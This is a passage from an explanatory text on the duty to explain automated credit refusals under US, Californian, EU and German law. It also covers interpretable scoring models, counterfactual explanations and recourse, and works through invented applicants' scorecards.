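If the chain had rejected him because of a background report from an outside company, a different law, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), would apply. The FCRA covers such reports as well as credit reports, and it requires an employer to give the applicant a copy of the report before rejecting him because of it.

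### A refused borrower

Now suppose Ines wants the loan for a family car. The CCPA does not apply to personal information that a financial institution collects subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), which protects people who seek financial products for personal, family or household use. The CCPA therefore does not cover what she enters on the application form. If the lender also uses her credit report, the CCPA exempts that use too, because the FCRA regulates it. For an ordinary consumer loan, a lender will rarely have to give the applicant a notice under section 7220 or an answer under section 7222.

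Ines's catering loan was different because GLBA does not cover loans for business purposes. The FCRA exemption would still apply to a credit report on her, so the lender's duties under California law would be clearest if its record of the missed payment came from an earlier account with the lender itself. The exemptions attach to particular data and activities, so a lender that mixes sources may have to explain only part of a calculation, which would not help Ines much.

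Federal law fills much of this gap. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must send the applicant an adverse-action notice within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The notice must either state the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that she did not meet the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, so a letter telling Ines only that she scored 2 and needed 10 would be unlawful.

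The lender has to choose which reasons were the principal ones. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts various methods and describes two. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of applicants who scored at or just above the threshold, or with the average of all applicants. The factors on which she fell furthest below the average are the reasons. With invented averages, the two methods give this result:

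| Factor | Ines | Average just above the threshold | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | +24 | +25 | 1 | +20 | none |
| Existing debt | −18 | −16 | 2 | −12 | 6 |
| Missed payments | −10 | −3 | 7 | −6 | 4 |
| Years in current job | +6 | +4 | none | +5 | none |

The main reason is the missed payment under the first method and her debt under the second. Both methods are lawful, and a lender that gave a single reason could truthfully send Ines either one. The commentary also does not require lenders to explain how a factor counted against someone, so a lender can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. It advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

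If the lender relied on a credit report, the FCRA also entitles Ines to the name of the agency that supplied it, a free copy, a way to dispute errors, and any credit score used, with the main factors that lowered it. So she might receive a bureau score, a few phrases such as "delinquent past or present credit obligations", and a way to check the record. She would not learn how the lender's own scorecard combined her data, which is what section 7222 covers. But most of the information she does get comes without her having to ask for an explanation of an algorithm she may not know exists, and whether or not a human took part in the decision. She can also sue a lender that fails to give proper reasons.

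The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In May 2022 it wrote that a lender cannot excuse a vague notice by saying its algorithm is too complicated to understand. In September 2023 it added that a lender cannot just tick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if the real reason is different. For example, a lender that refused someone because of a model's assessment of their spending habits could not give "insufficient income" as the reason.

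The bureau has since pulled back from guidance in general, and it withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. This has a limited effect on the explanations lenders must give, because circulars only interpret the law. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B. The changes to Regulation B that the bureau proposed in November 2025 concerned discrimination and would not alter the notice requirements. A lender in 2026 may expect fewer federal investigations, but a refused applicant can still sue it under the same statute and regulation.

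## Interpretable classifiers and the reasons they can give

A lender whose model adds up points can take the reasons for a decision directly from the calculation. Ines's scorecard works this way, but it is cruder than most lenders' scorecards because it gives a point for every €100 of income without limit. Someone with no debts who earns €20,000 a month could miss a dozen payments and still get a loan. Lenders usually avoid this by dividing each feature into bands and giving each band a fixed number of points.

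In an invented scorecard, every applicant starts with 20 points and needs 50 to get a loan. Lena is a new applicant.

| Feature | Points | Lena | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20 | | 20 |
| Monthly income | 0 below €1,500; 10 from €1,500 to €2,500; 20 above | €2,100 | 10 |
| Late payments | 25 for none; 10 for one; 0 for more | 1 | 10 |
| Years at address | 0 under two; 5 for two to five; 10 for more | 1 | 0 |
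| Credit lines | 10 for up to two; 0 for more | 3 | 0 |
| Score | | | 40 |

The bank refuses her. It can also convert any score *S* into an estimated risk of default, meaning that the borrower fails to repay:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp((*S* − 20)/15))

Lena's score of 40 puts her odds of repaying at exp((40 − 20)/15), or about 3.8 to 1, so her risk of default is 1/4.8, or about 21%. At the pass mark of 50, the risk is about 12%. Each additional 10 points roughly halves the odds of default.

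### The letter Lena should get

The bank could truthfully write that Lena's late payment earned her 10 points, but that would mislead her. A clean record earns 25, so the late payment lowered her score by 15 points. On a banded scorecard, a person can't make much sense of her points unless she also knows how many were available.

The explanation that the Bayreuth court ordered, which gives the score without each item, has the same problem. Lena's score falls to 30 if the bank leaves out the whole late-payments row, but rises to 55 if it leaves out only the late payment. Only the second figure shows how much the payment lowered her score.

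A good letter would be something like this:

A lender that uses a points-based model can tell a refused applicant exactly how her score was calculated. Suppose the lender requires 50 points, and its software gives everyone 20 and adds more based on four facts. An applicant scores 40 and is refused without any staff review. The refusal letter can explain that her income of €2,100 a month added 10 of a possible 20 points, and that she got 10 points instead of 25 for repayment because she paid one loan instalment late, the one due on 1 March. She got none of the 10 points for time at her address, because she has lived there for one year and the points start at two, and none of the 10 points for credit lines, because she has three and the limit is two. The letter can add that without the late payment she would have scored 55 and got the loan, and that she can send proof if the record of it is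 wrong. It can also tell her that she can ask a member of staff to look at the application again and raise anything she thinks they should consider, and that the refusal will not count against her if she reapplies.

This letter should satisfy the Court of Justice's standard. Lena learns, in words she can follow, which data the bank used and the procedure it actually applied to them, and the last sentence covers the consequences. The date of the instalment matters as much as the points, since she cannot dispute a late payment she cannot identify. The letter leaves out the risk formula, which is probably right given the Court's view of complex formulas. But if the bank has stored the 21% figure, it is information about her and belongs in the copy of her data.

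The letter contains more explanation than California requires, since the score and the points are optional there. It would still need a few lines on her other rights under the CCPA and how to use them.

The letter gives one change that would have reversed the refusal. An income above €2,500, more than five years at the address, or one fewer credit line would also have been enough, since each would have brought her score to exactly 50.

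### Where the points come from

Developers usually derive a scorecard from a logistic regression, a statistical model that turns a weighted sum into a probability:

*z* = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + … + βₚ*x*ₚ, and risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

Each *x* is a feature and each β is its weight. The sum *z* is the logarithm of the odds of default. If the weight on the number of late payments is 0.7, each additional late payment multiplies the odds by exp(0.7), or about 2.

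The software finds the weights from past loans. For each loan it computes a loss, which is −log(risk) if the borrower defaulted and −log(1 − risk) if the borrower repaid. A confident prediction that turns out wrong therefore costs a great deal. The software then looks for the weights with the lowest average loss. Given 200 features, it will normally find some use for all 200, and nobody could write a short letter about the result. Sparse logistic regression prevents this by adding a penalty for the size of the weights:

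minimise: average loss + λ(|β₁| + … + |βₚ|)

As the developer raises λ, more of the weights become exactly zero and their features drop out of the model. The developer usually tries several values and tests each on loans that were not used to set the weights. The statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced this method, the lasso, in 1996.

To create income bands, the developer replaces income with yes-or-no features such as "income between €1,500 and €2,500" and fits a weight for each. The developer then multiplies each weight by a scale factor and rounds the result to get points. On Lena's scorecard, more points mean a higher predicted chance of repaying, and the scale factor is 15. A weight of 1.6 for having no late payments becomes 24, which the bank rounds to 25. Rounding makes the sum easy to check, but it can raise an exact total of 48 to the pass mark or lower a total of 52 to it. Some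 newer methods avoid rounding by searching directly for the best whole-number points.

### Rule lists

A rule list has no sum at all. The bank goes through the rules in order and applies the first that fits:

1. If the applicant has two or more late payments, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if monthly income is below €1,500, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant has one late payment and at least three credit lines, refuse.
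4. Otherwise, grant the loan.

Lena meets the third rule, so the bank can give her reason in one sentence, and her address plays no part in it. That reason doesn't show how close she came to a different decision. Longer rule lists are harder to explain than they look, because the tenth rule decides a case only when none of the first nine applies.

To fit a rule list, software first collects candidate conditions that occur often enough in the past loans. It then looks for the ordered list with the lowest value of

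share of past cases it gets wrong + *C* × number of rules

If the penalty per rule, *C*, is 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of the cases. Finding the best list is hard because 100 candidate conditions can form about 9 billion ordered lists of five. Exact algorithms shorten the search by discarding all lists that start with the same rules once those rules guarantee a worse result than the best complete list found so far. Simpler algorithms choose one rule at a time, which is faster but can miss the best list.

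### Generalized additive models

A generalized additive model replaces each weight with a curve. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) defines such models as sums of functions of one feature each:

*z* = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ)

Lena's scorecard belongs to this family, but its curves are step functions. In a smoother model, risk might fall quickly as income rises to €2,000 and hardly at all above €4,000. The bank explains a refusal by reading off the height of each curve at the applicant's values.

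The explainable boosting machine is a modern way of fitting the curves. It starts with flat lines, then fits a very small decision tree to the model's remaining errors, using only the first feature. It adds a small fraction of that tree's correction, moves on to the next feature, and cycles through all of them thousands of times. Because every tree uses one feature, the software can add up all the trees for income into a single income curve. It usually repeats the process on resampled data and averages the results. It can also add a limited number of terms for pairs of features, which allow, for example, three credit lines to matter more at a low income than at a high one.

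The software centres each curve on the average past borrower, so Lena's contributions would show how she compares with that borrower. The official commentary on Regulation B allows American lenders to choose which reasons to give by a similar comparison.

Curves fitted this closely can have odd dips. If a few borrowers with incomes near €2,150 happened to default, Lena could learn that earning €50 more would have lowered her score. Developers can prevent this by requiring a curve to move in only one direction, so that more income never lowers a score.

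### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argued that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and can cause great harm, and that developers should build models people can read in the first place.

A post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to an opaque model, because if it matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of applicants misdescribes it for the other 10%, and a refused applicant cannot tell which group she is in. Lena's letter avoids this problem because it sets out the calculation itself.

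Rudin also denied that interpretable models must be less accurate. If many models fit the data about equally well, some of them are probably simple. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), she and a co-author wrote that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model, and that it is unclear whether a high-stakes decision ever needs an opaque one. She proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable one performs as well, or at least that the opaque model's developer should have to report how well interpretable methods did.

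She complained that the GDPR required only an explanation, and that it was unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate. The Court of Justice has since resolved much of this uncertainty by requiring an account of the procedure actually applied, but it did not require interpretable models.

The usual objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate. A scorecard adds up separate effects, so it misses combinations unless somebody builds them in. A lender with a less accurate model refuses more people who would have repaid, and a clear letter explaining the refusal does little to make up for it. A loss of two percentage points in accuracy means 200 more wrong classifications in every 10,000 applications. Whether an interpretable model actually loses accuracy has to be measured.

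### The FICO challenge

The Fair Isaac Corporation, or FICO, produces the most widely used consumer credit score in the United States. In 2018 it gave researchers real data on applications for home equity lines of credit, which are loans secured on a house. It asked them to predict whether applicants would repay and to explain both their model and its individual predictions.

*AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes an entry made up of two rules with three conditions each. The entry classified 72% of applicants correctly, while the best model of any kind reached about 74%. To judge the entries, FICO showed data scientists who knew the field each model's explanations without its predictions and asked them to guess the predictions. The accuracy of their guesses counted for 70% of an entry's mark and their speed for 30%.

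*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) describes a larger model entered by a team that included Rudin. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) explains that the team sorted the features into ten groups of one to four related features each. A small additive model computes a risk for each group, and a second logistic regression combines the ten risks. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) works through one applicant whose delinquency group, the record of missed payments, had a risk of 0.68. The weighted total was above 0.5, so the model classified that applicant as high risk. The model ranks the groups by their scores and gives the top two as reasons.

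The challenge showed that a tiny model can come close to the best one on real credit data, but the data suited simple models. Rudin's team pointed out that each of the 23 features was already meaningful by itself, and that most algorithms perform almost equally well on such data. A simple model would probably have more trouble matching the best one on raw bank transactions.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

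The strongest opaque models for tables of data used to be boosted trees, such as XGBoost and CatBoost, which add up the predictions of hundreds or thousands of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Tabular foundation models now compete with them. These are large neural networks trained in advance on a great many tables. Given a table of past cases, they predict new cases without a separate training run.

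*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that explainable boosting machines performed competitively with XGBoost and with random forests, another tree method, on several standard datasets. The most detailed recent test comes from medicine. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared models that predict heart disease from survey answers. Target leakage means that some inputs give away the answer, which makes a model look better than it is. Once the researchers had controlled for this, the models came out nearly level, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

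| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | Interpretable | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 0.8430 |
| Multilayer perceptron | Neural network | 0.8432 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 0.8439 |
| TabICL | Tabular foundation model | 0.8440 |

The explainable boosting machine was within 0.005 of every other model, a gap the researchers had decided beforehand to treat as negligible. It also scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

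Models with equal scores still treated some individuals differently. The interpretable model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.99 with those of the tree-based models, but only 0.83 with those of the foundation models. In lending, two equally accurate models could therefore refuse different people. Someone in Lena's position could learn exactly why one model refused her, even though an equally accurate one would have accepted her.

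Other results favour the opaque models. *TabTune* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 85–88% for tabular foundation models and 83–86% for boosted trees, and describes the gain as typically 2 to 4 percentage points. The foundation model TabPFN also gave more reliable probabilities, which matters to a lender that sets its threshold by risk. Its calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual rates, stayed below 0.05, while that of tree ensembles often exceeded 0.08. In *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network designed to be interpretable beat the standard interpretable models on every dataset tested except one, where logistic regression did as well.

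An interpretable model therefore loses anywhere from no measurable accuracy to a few points, depending on the data. A lender can find out how much only by building both kinds of model and comparing them, as Rudin wanted developers to do. The choice between the two may also become less stark. GAMformer, from 2024, uses a foundation model to produce the curves of a generalized additive model in one pass. Other methods show which past cases a prediction depends on. A bank using one could tell Lena which earlier borrowers counted against her, although those borrowers have privacy rights too.

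### When a readable model gives poor reasons

An additive model with 300 terms is interpretable in the sense that a person can read any one of them. Suppose the bank uses such a model to refuse Lena, and the four largest terms account for a quarter of her shortfall. A letter with four reasons would be true but leave out most of the explanation, and a letter with 300 would not be concise. Adding terms for pairs of features makes this worse, since 50 features form 1,225 possible pairs. With that many terms, the bank has to choose and summarise much as it would with a thousand trees.

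Correlated features cause a less obvious problem. Suppose the bank records both the number of credit lines and the total credit limit, which tend to rise together. The bank can then estimate their combined effect from past loans, but has little evidence for how to divide it between them. One fit might take off 10 points for Lena's credit lines and none for her limit, another might take off 5 for each, and a third might take off 15 for the lines and add 5 for the limit. All three give nearly everyone almost the same score, but each would lead to a letter with different reasons, faithful to the model used. A sparse fit tends to keep one of the two features and drop the other, and the choice can change when the bank refits the model on next year's loans.

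If Lena closed a credit line because of the letter, she would gain points without necessarily becoming a safer borrower. Grouping related features, as Rudin's team did for FICO, reduces this problem because the effect of the whole group is more stable than that of any one feature, but it also makes the reason vaguer.

Some models are readable only to people with training. The people who guessed the models' predictions in FICO's challenge were data scientists, so their success is little evidence that borrowers could do the same. A statistician can understand a weight of 0.7 on the log-odds, but a lender that sent Lena a table of such weights would probably violate both laws' requirement of plain language.

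A person can understand a weight completely and still see no justification for it. Lena's scorecard gives no points to someone who moved house last year. The learning algorithm found that recent movers defaulted more often, and the bank can tell her that, but nobody at the bank needs to have asked why, or whether it is fair to hold a move against her. Both laws deal mainly with how the software used her data. A published scorecard at least lets other people argue about the weights, as they have in Germany.

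### SCHUFA's points score

SCHUFA, the credit bureau whose scores the Court of Justice considered in 2023, now has a scorecard that anyone can read. It launched on 17 March 2026, according to BIIA (2026), a trade association for business information companies, and more than 900,000 new users had registered for SCHUFA's account and its partner app by 20 April.

The score runs from 100 to 999 points, and SCHUFA calculates it by adding up the points for twelve criteria. Consumers and companies see the same number, which should prevent a discrepancy like the one in CK's case. BIIA reports that SCHUFA chose the twelve from 250 possible criteria. Five of them carry 655 of the 999 points:

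| Criterion | Points | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100 to 264 | Recently settled | None |
| Inquiries about accounts and credit cards, past year | 0 to 117 | Three or more | None |
| Inquiries outside banking, past year | 0 to 99 | Four or more | None or one |
| Time at current address | 0 to 94 | Up to seven months | 20 years or more |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0 to 81 | Under six months | 15 years or more |

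The points for a settled default rise to 135 after a year and 152 after two. If a default is still open, SCHUFA calculates no score and only tells the company about the default, so the points do not explain the most serious cases. The two criteria for inquiries together account for about 22% of the maximum score, which fits SCHUFA's statement that it halved their weight from 40% in the old bank score to around 20%. Several inquiries about accounts and cards within 28 days now count as one, which helps people who use comparison websites.

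SCHUFA's address criterion has a weight that a person can read and still object to. Someone who moves after 20 years loses 94 points, not much less than the 112 lost for a default settled two years ago. SCHUFA justifies the criterion with statistics showing that people who have lived somewhere only briefly are more likely to get into payment difficulties.

Many consumers do not find this convincing. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, collects complaints that advice centres received between March and May. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts had a score of 695. A 22-year-old objected that the short histories normal at that age counted as risks. Another consumer asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" Some said they had received only general explanations of their own scores, and one man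 could correct the age of his address only by paying for an official certificate. vzbv chose striking cases, so they do not show how common such problems are, but they do suggest that people still dispute scores even when anyone can check the arithmetic.

SCHUFA's new score replaces six scores for different industries. About a quarter of the companies that used the old scores have adopted it, including eight of the 100 largest customers, and SCHUFA expects about half to have done so by the end of 2026. Companies have until the end of 2028 to switch, partly because banks generally need their supervisor's approval.

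### Did German law prompt it?

No German statute required the new score when it launched. SCHUFA says it introduced the score because its previous scores dated from 2016, people now shop and borrow differently, and they want transparency and control over their data. BIIA also attributes the company's move towards openness to Tanja Birkholz, who became chief executive about five years earlier, before the Court's 2023 judgment.

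Legal pressure was still building, however. After that judgment, the German government proposed a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, and the Bundestag document containing the bill lists the SCHUFA ruling among its reasons. According to a talk by Blasek (2025), the draft would have required scoring companies to disclose the weights of the criteria that most influence a score. The bill lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term, but Blasek called its direction unavoidable and listed it, with the Court's rulings, among the challenges facing credit bureaus. SCHUFA had good reason to expect such a duty, and this probably played some part in the design.

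On 17 April 2026, a month after the launch, the Bundestag passed the act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive, which includes a new version of section 37a (Noerr, *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed*, 2026). The act was due to take effect on 20 November, according to iff (2026), a research institute for financial services. In the committee's text, published by the Bundestag, section 37a allows credit scoring as an exception to Article 22 under national law, subject to conditions. It replaces the provision that the Wiesbaden court had doubted. According to vzbv, it also sets requirements for transparency and for the data that companies may use.

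In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned four Dresden judgments that had ordered SCHUFA to explain its 2023 scores in more detail, according to *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026). The court held that the duty to explain arises only if a score was decisive for a decision with significant effects. The person must prove this, but it is enough at first that SCHUFA sent a company the score and the company turned the person down soon afterwards. Where the duty exists, SCHUFA's 2023 letters, which gave scores, rating levels and types of data, were not enough. The Dresden judges must now decide how much more SCHUFA has to explain.

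The published points also do not cover everything SCHUFA sells. The broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that SCHUFA has offered banks a separate mortgage score since summer 2025, that banks request it about 300 times a week, and that some large customers can get data from a pool of 40 criteria. According to *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026), SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score. An applicant refused a mortgage could therefore add up the points for all twelve criteria correctly and get a score the bank never used.

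## Counterfactual explanations

When the bank told Lena that she would have got the loan without the late payment, it gave her a counterfactual explanation, the form that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They define a counterfactual as a statement of the values that led to a score and of other values that would have led to a different score if everything else had stayed the same. In their example, a lender refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant at £45,000.

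"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2018) proposes counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one next time. A single counterfactual rarely does all three well, and many of the arguments about the method stem from this.

### How the search works

To find a counterfactual, software looks for an altered copy of the person's data that gets the wanted result and differs from the real data as little as possible. It solves

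min over *x*′, max over λ: λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

- *x* is the person's real data, here Lena's income of €2,100, one late payment, one year at her address and three credit lines.
- *x*′ is the altered copy.
- *f*(*x*′) is the score that the model, left exactly as it is, gives the altered copy.
- *y*′ is the wanted score, here 50.
- *d*(*x*, *x*′) is the distance between the real data and the copy.
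- λ sets how heavily a missed target counts compared with distance.

The software starts with a small λ, finds the copy with the lowest total, and raises λ until that copy's score is close enough to the target. Lena's unaltered data have a distance of 0 but miss the target by 10 points, so their total is λ × 10², or 100λ. Suppose that raising her income just above €2,500 counts as a distance of 0.5 and gives a score of exactly 50. That copy's total is then 0.5 whatever λ is. The unaltered data have the lower total until λ reaches 0.005, and the altered copy has the lower total above that.

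The squared term penalises scores above the target as well as below it. Without the late payment Lena would score 55, which is 5 above the target of 50 and adds 25λ to the total. As λ grows, the software drops this copy in favour of one that scores exactly 50, although 55 would suit Lena just as well. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) avoids this problem by minimising the distance on the sole condition that the decision changes.

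The model appears in the formula only through its output, so software can feed it altered copies of an application and read off the scores without knowing how it computes them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell used an optimiser that also draws on a neural network's internal slopes, but other search methods require only the outputs. The applicant receives a sentence and never sees the model, so a lender can describe a refusal by a thousand decision trees as briefly as a refusal by Lena's scorecard.

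### Which change is nearest

Any one of four changes would have got Lena the loan, and which is "nearest" depends on how the lender measures distance. Euros and years have no common unit, so Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested dividing each difference by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical gap between a person's value and the median, and then adding up the results. A €400 difference in income then counts for less when incomes vary widely than when most people earn about the same.

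Suppose two lenders use Lena's scorecard but have different customers. At lender A, the typical gaps between customers are €800 of income, one credit line and five years at an address. At lender B, they are €300, two credit lines and five years.

| Change | Lena's score | Difference | Distance, lender A | Distance, lender B | Time she would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No late payment | 55 | 1 payment | undefined | undefined | She cannot undo it |
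| Income above €2,500 | 50 | €400 | 0.5 | 1.3 | Perhaps a year |
| One credit line fewer | 50 | 1 line | 1.0 | 0.5 | A few days |
| More than five years at the address | 50 | 4 years | 0.8 | 0.8 | Over four years |

Lender A would tell Lena about her income and lender B about her credit lines, although both refused her on the same points. The distance for late payments is undefined. More than half of the customers have none, so the typical gap is zero and the formula divides by zero. A developer has to replace that zero with another number, and the choice determines whether applicants are ever told about late payments.

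The choice of distance measure matters even more with a neural network. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell trained one to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. For each student, they then searched for the nearest altered version that would receive an average prediction. One student had an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With an unscaled distance, the nearest version had a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. With the scaled distance, the nearest version had the same grade average as the student and an exam score of 34.9.

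No formula can determine which of Lena's four changes the bank should mention. If the record is wrong, she needs to know about the late payment. If it is right and she needs the money this month, she would rather know about the credit line.

### From explanation to recourse

Recourse is a change that the person can actually make and that would reverse the result. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, separated it from explanation and gave it a formula of its own:

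minimise cost(*a*; *x*), subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = +1 and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

Here *a* is a set of changes to the person's data, and +1 is the decision the person wants. *A*(*x*) contains only the changes open to this person, so for Lena it excludes any change to the late payment and lets her time at the address increase only as time passes. The cost is the lender's estimate of how hard each change is. Ustun and colleagues measured it using the person's percentile before and after the change, reasoning that going from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income is harder than going from the 50th to the 55th.

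Their software can prove that a person has no recourse, which a search for counterfactuals can't do because it may have missed a change that would work. It can also list several ways to reverse a decision. One customer turned down by a model could have reversed the result by raising the latest credit card payment from nothing to $790, or by paying $515 and having one more month with a zero balance.

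Ustun and colleagues then trained and audited credit models on data about 30,000 credit card customers. The models were sparse logistic regressions, which developers use to keep scorecards short. Raising the penalty on the weights hardly changed the models' error, but it removed features that people could influence and left some customers with no way to get approved. Customers who could still get approved typically had to move at least 39 percentiles on some feature, up from 20 with a small penalty. The obstacle was a feature recording whether a customer had ever defaulted, which the developer could have replaced with one for recent defaults.

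A second audit left people under 35 out of the training data. The typical young adult then needed a shift of 66 percentiles to get approval, compared with 14 when the data included all ages.

Short, readable models therefore do not guarantee recourse. If Lena's scorecard took points off for any late payment, however old, she could follow every step of it and still be unable to regain those points.

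### Changes that bring other changes

A counterfactual changes some features and holds the rest constant, which people usually can't do. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a bank that adds an applicant's salary to five times their savings and lends if the total reaches $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has saved $25,000, so the total falls $25,000 short. A counterfactual search would return a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 in savings and brings the total to exactly $225,000, so the $25,000 raise in the counterfactual is two and a half times what the applicant needs.

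They tested this on German credit data, using causal links they had estimated themselves. For 50 people with unfavourable predictions, the changes suggested by counterfactuals took 39% more effort on average than the easiest causal route when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

The error can also go the other way. Ines, whose first scorecard counted two points for each year in her job, was 8 points short of the 10 she needed. Her bank could truthfully have told her that she would have got the loan with €800 more a month. But if she found a new job that paid €800 more, she would gain 8 points and lose the 6 for her three years in the old one, and the bank would refuse her again with a score of 4. If she stayed a year and got a raise of €600, she would have exactly 10.

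Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, also contrast a new job with a raise. Both can increase income, but a new job resets the applicant's time in the job. The applicant may not know that this counts, because the lender mentioned only income. Ustun and colleagues had already seen this risk and suggested that a lender could list the features that must not change, or recommend a change large enough to leave a margin.

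Karimi and colleagues propose that lenders look for the easiest action for an applicant to take, accounting for all its effects. But to do this, a lender would need to know how income, savings, jobs and debts affect each other. According to the review *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), later work proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. The same work offered a method that succeeds with high probability and requires knowing only which features affect which.

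Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell deliberately left causal models out of their counterfactual explanations. They thought accurate ones too difficult to build and to explain to lay people, and they pointed out that someone checking her file for mistakes doesn't need one. This is a good argument when the aim is to contest a decision. If the missed payment on a customer's file is an error, the bank can delete it without affecting her job or income. The argument is weaker when the aim is to advise her about future decisions, and they accepted that links between features could undermine a counterfactual used for that purpose.

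### What the lender leaves out

Barocas and colleagues object most strongly to the power that counterfactual explanations give lenders. The lender chooses which features to mention, how to scale them and which outcome to target. It can tell an applicant how to qualify for a loan with a high interest rate, even the rate that earns it the most, and leave out what a cheaper loan would take. To give good advice, it would have to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, which means collecting more data than the decision required.

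A counterfactual can also hide the features that a person can't change. Suppose a lender's scorecard gave 10 points to everyone over 35. The lender could tell a 30-year-old applicant to close a credit line, and the advice would be true and useful. But the applicant wouldn't learn from it that age had counted as much as the credit line.

In the law school experiment, the nearest counterfactuals for black students also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell warned that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part. Developers make this problem worse when they restrict the search to things people can change so that the advice is usable, because the software will then never report race or age.

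The usual reply is that lenders should send several counterfactuals. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommended this themselves, and it would let Lena choose between the credit line and the raise. The lender would still have some discretion, though less than before, and lenders worry that many such statements together would reveal the model. Barocas and colleagues proposed that lenders should at least have to disclose how they generate their explanations. They also suggested a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the duty lawyers owe their clients, and research into what people actually do with the advice. The disclosure would cost lenders little, and it would have shown Lena why lenders A and B gave her different answers.

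### When the model changes first

Lenders retrain their models regularly, so a person may follow the advice and find that it no longer works. Lena is particularly at risk because closing a credit line would bring her score to exactly 50. If next year's scorecard gave 8 points for two credit lines instead of 10, the bank would refuse her again.

Researchers have tried to build in a margin by assuming that the model's weights may move by up to a fixed amount and looking for the easiest change that works even in the worst case. For Lena this might mean closing the credit line and also raising her income, which would bring her to 60. ROAR, an earlier algorithm of this kind, could recommend changes that took much more effort. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (2025) gives a method that provably finds the easiest robust change for generalized linear models, which include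 logistic regression. With linear models, its recommendations usually still worked after the model changed, while those of earlier methods either worked less often or required substantially more effort. The guarantee still depends on the lender's guess about how far its model will move, and a recession could make that guess wrong.

The advice can also change the model. If a bank persuaded thousands of people to close a credit line, having two lines would no longer distinguish careful borrowers, and the next scorecard might give fewer points for it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) defines a standard for such advice. If the old model would accept someone who followed the advice, the updated model must accept them too, however much of its data comes from people who did the same. Advice that makes someone a safer borrower is more likely to meet this standard than advice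 that only improves their score.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed something simpler. The lender could keep using the old model for the person it had refused, or promise by contract to lend if she met the terms within a set time. A six-month promise would help Lena more than an algorithm's margin. The bank would risk lending to someone its new model rates as unsafe, which is probably why the idea has remained a proposal. Neither the GDPR nor California's rules require such a promise.

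### What paragraph 62 endorses

In paragraph 62 of its 2025 judgment, the Court of Justice suggested a counterfactual for CK, which the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" sufficiently transparent and intelligible. The GDPR uses "transparent" and "intelligible" to describe how a controller must present information. Paragraph 61 deals with the content, and it requires an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. The Court's press release also presents a counterfactual as a way to meet the requirements of transparency and intelligibility. Some lenders may still read paragraph 62 as approval of counterfactuals on their own, and they could argue that the Court attached no further condition.

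Suppose Lena's bank had sent only the sentence about the late payment. That sentence would be true whether the bank had used the scorecard or the rule list, even though a higher income would have helped her only under the scorecard. So it can hardly describe the procedure the bank applied.

The sentence also leaves out the other criteria, such as how long Lena has lived at her address, and she can't contest a criterion she doesn't know about.

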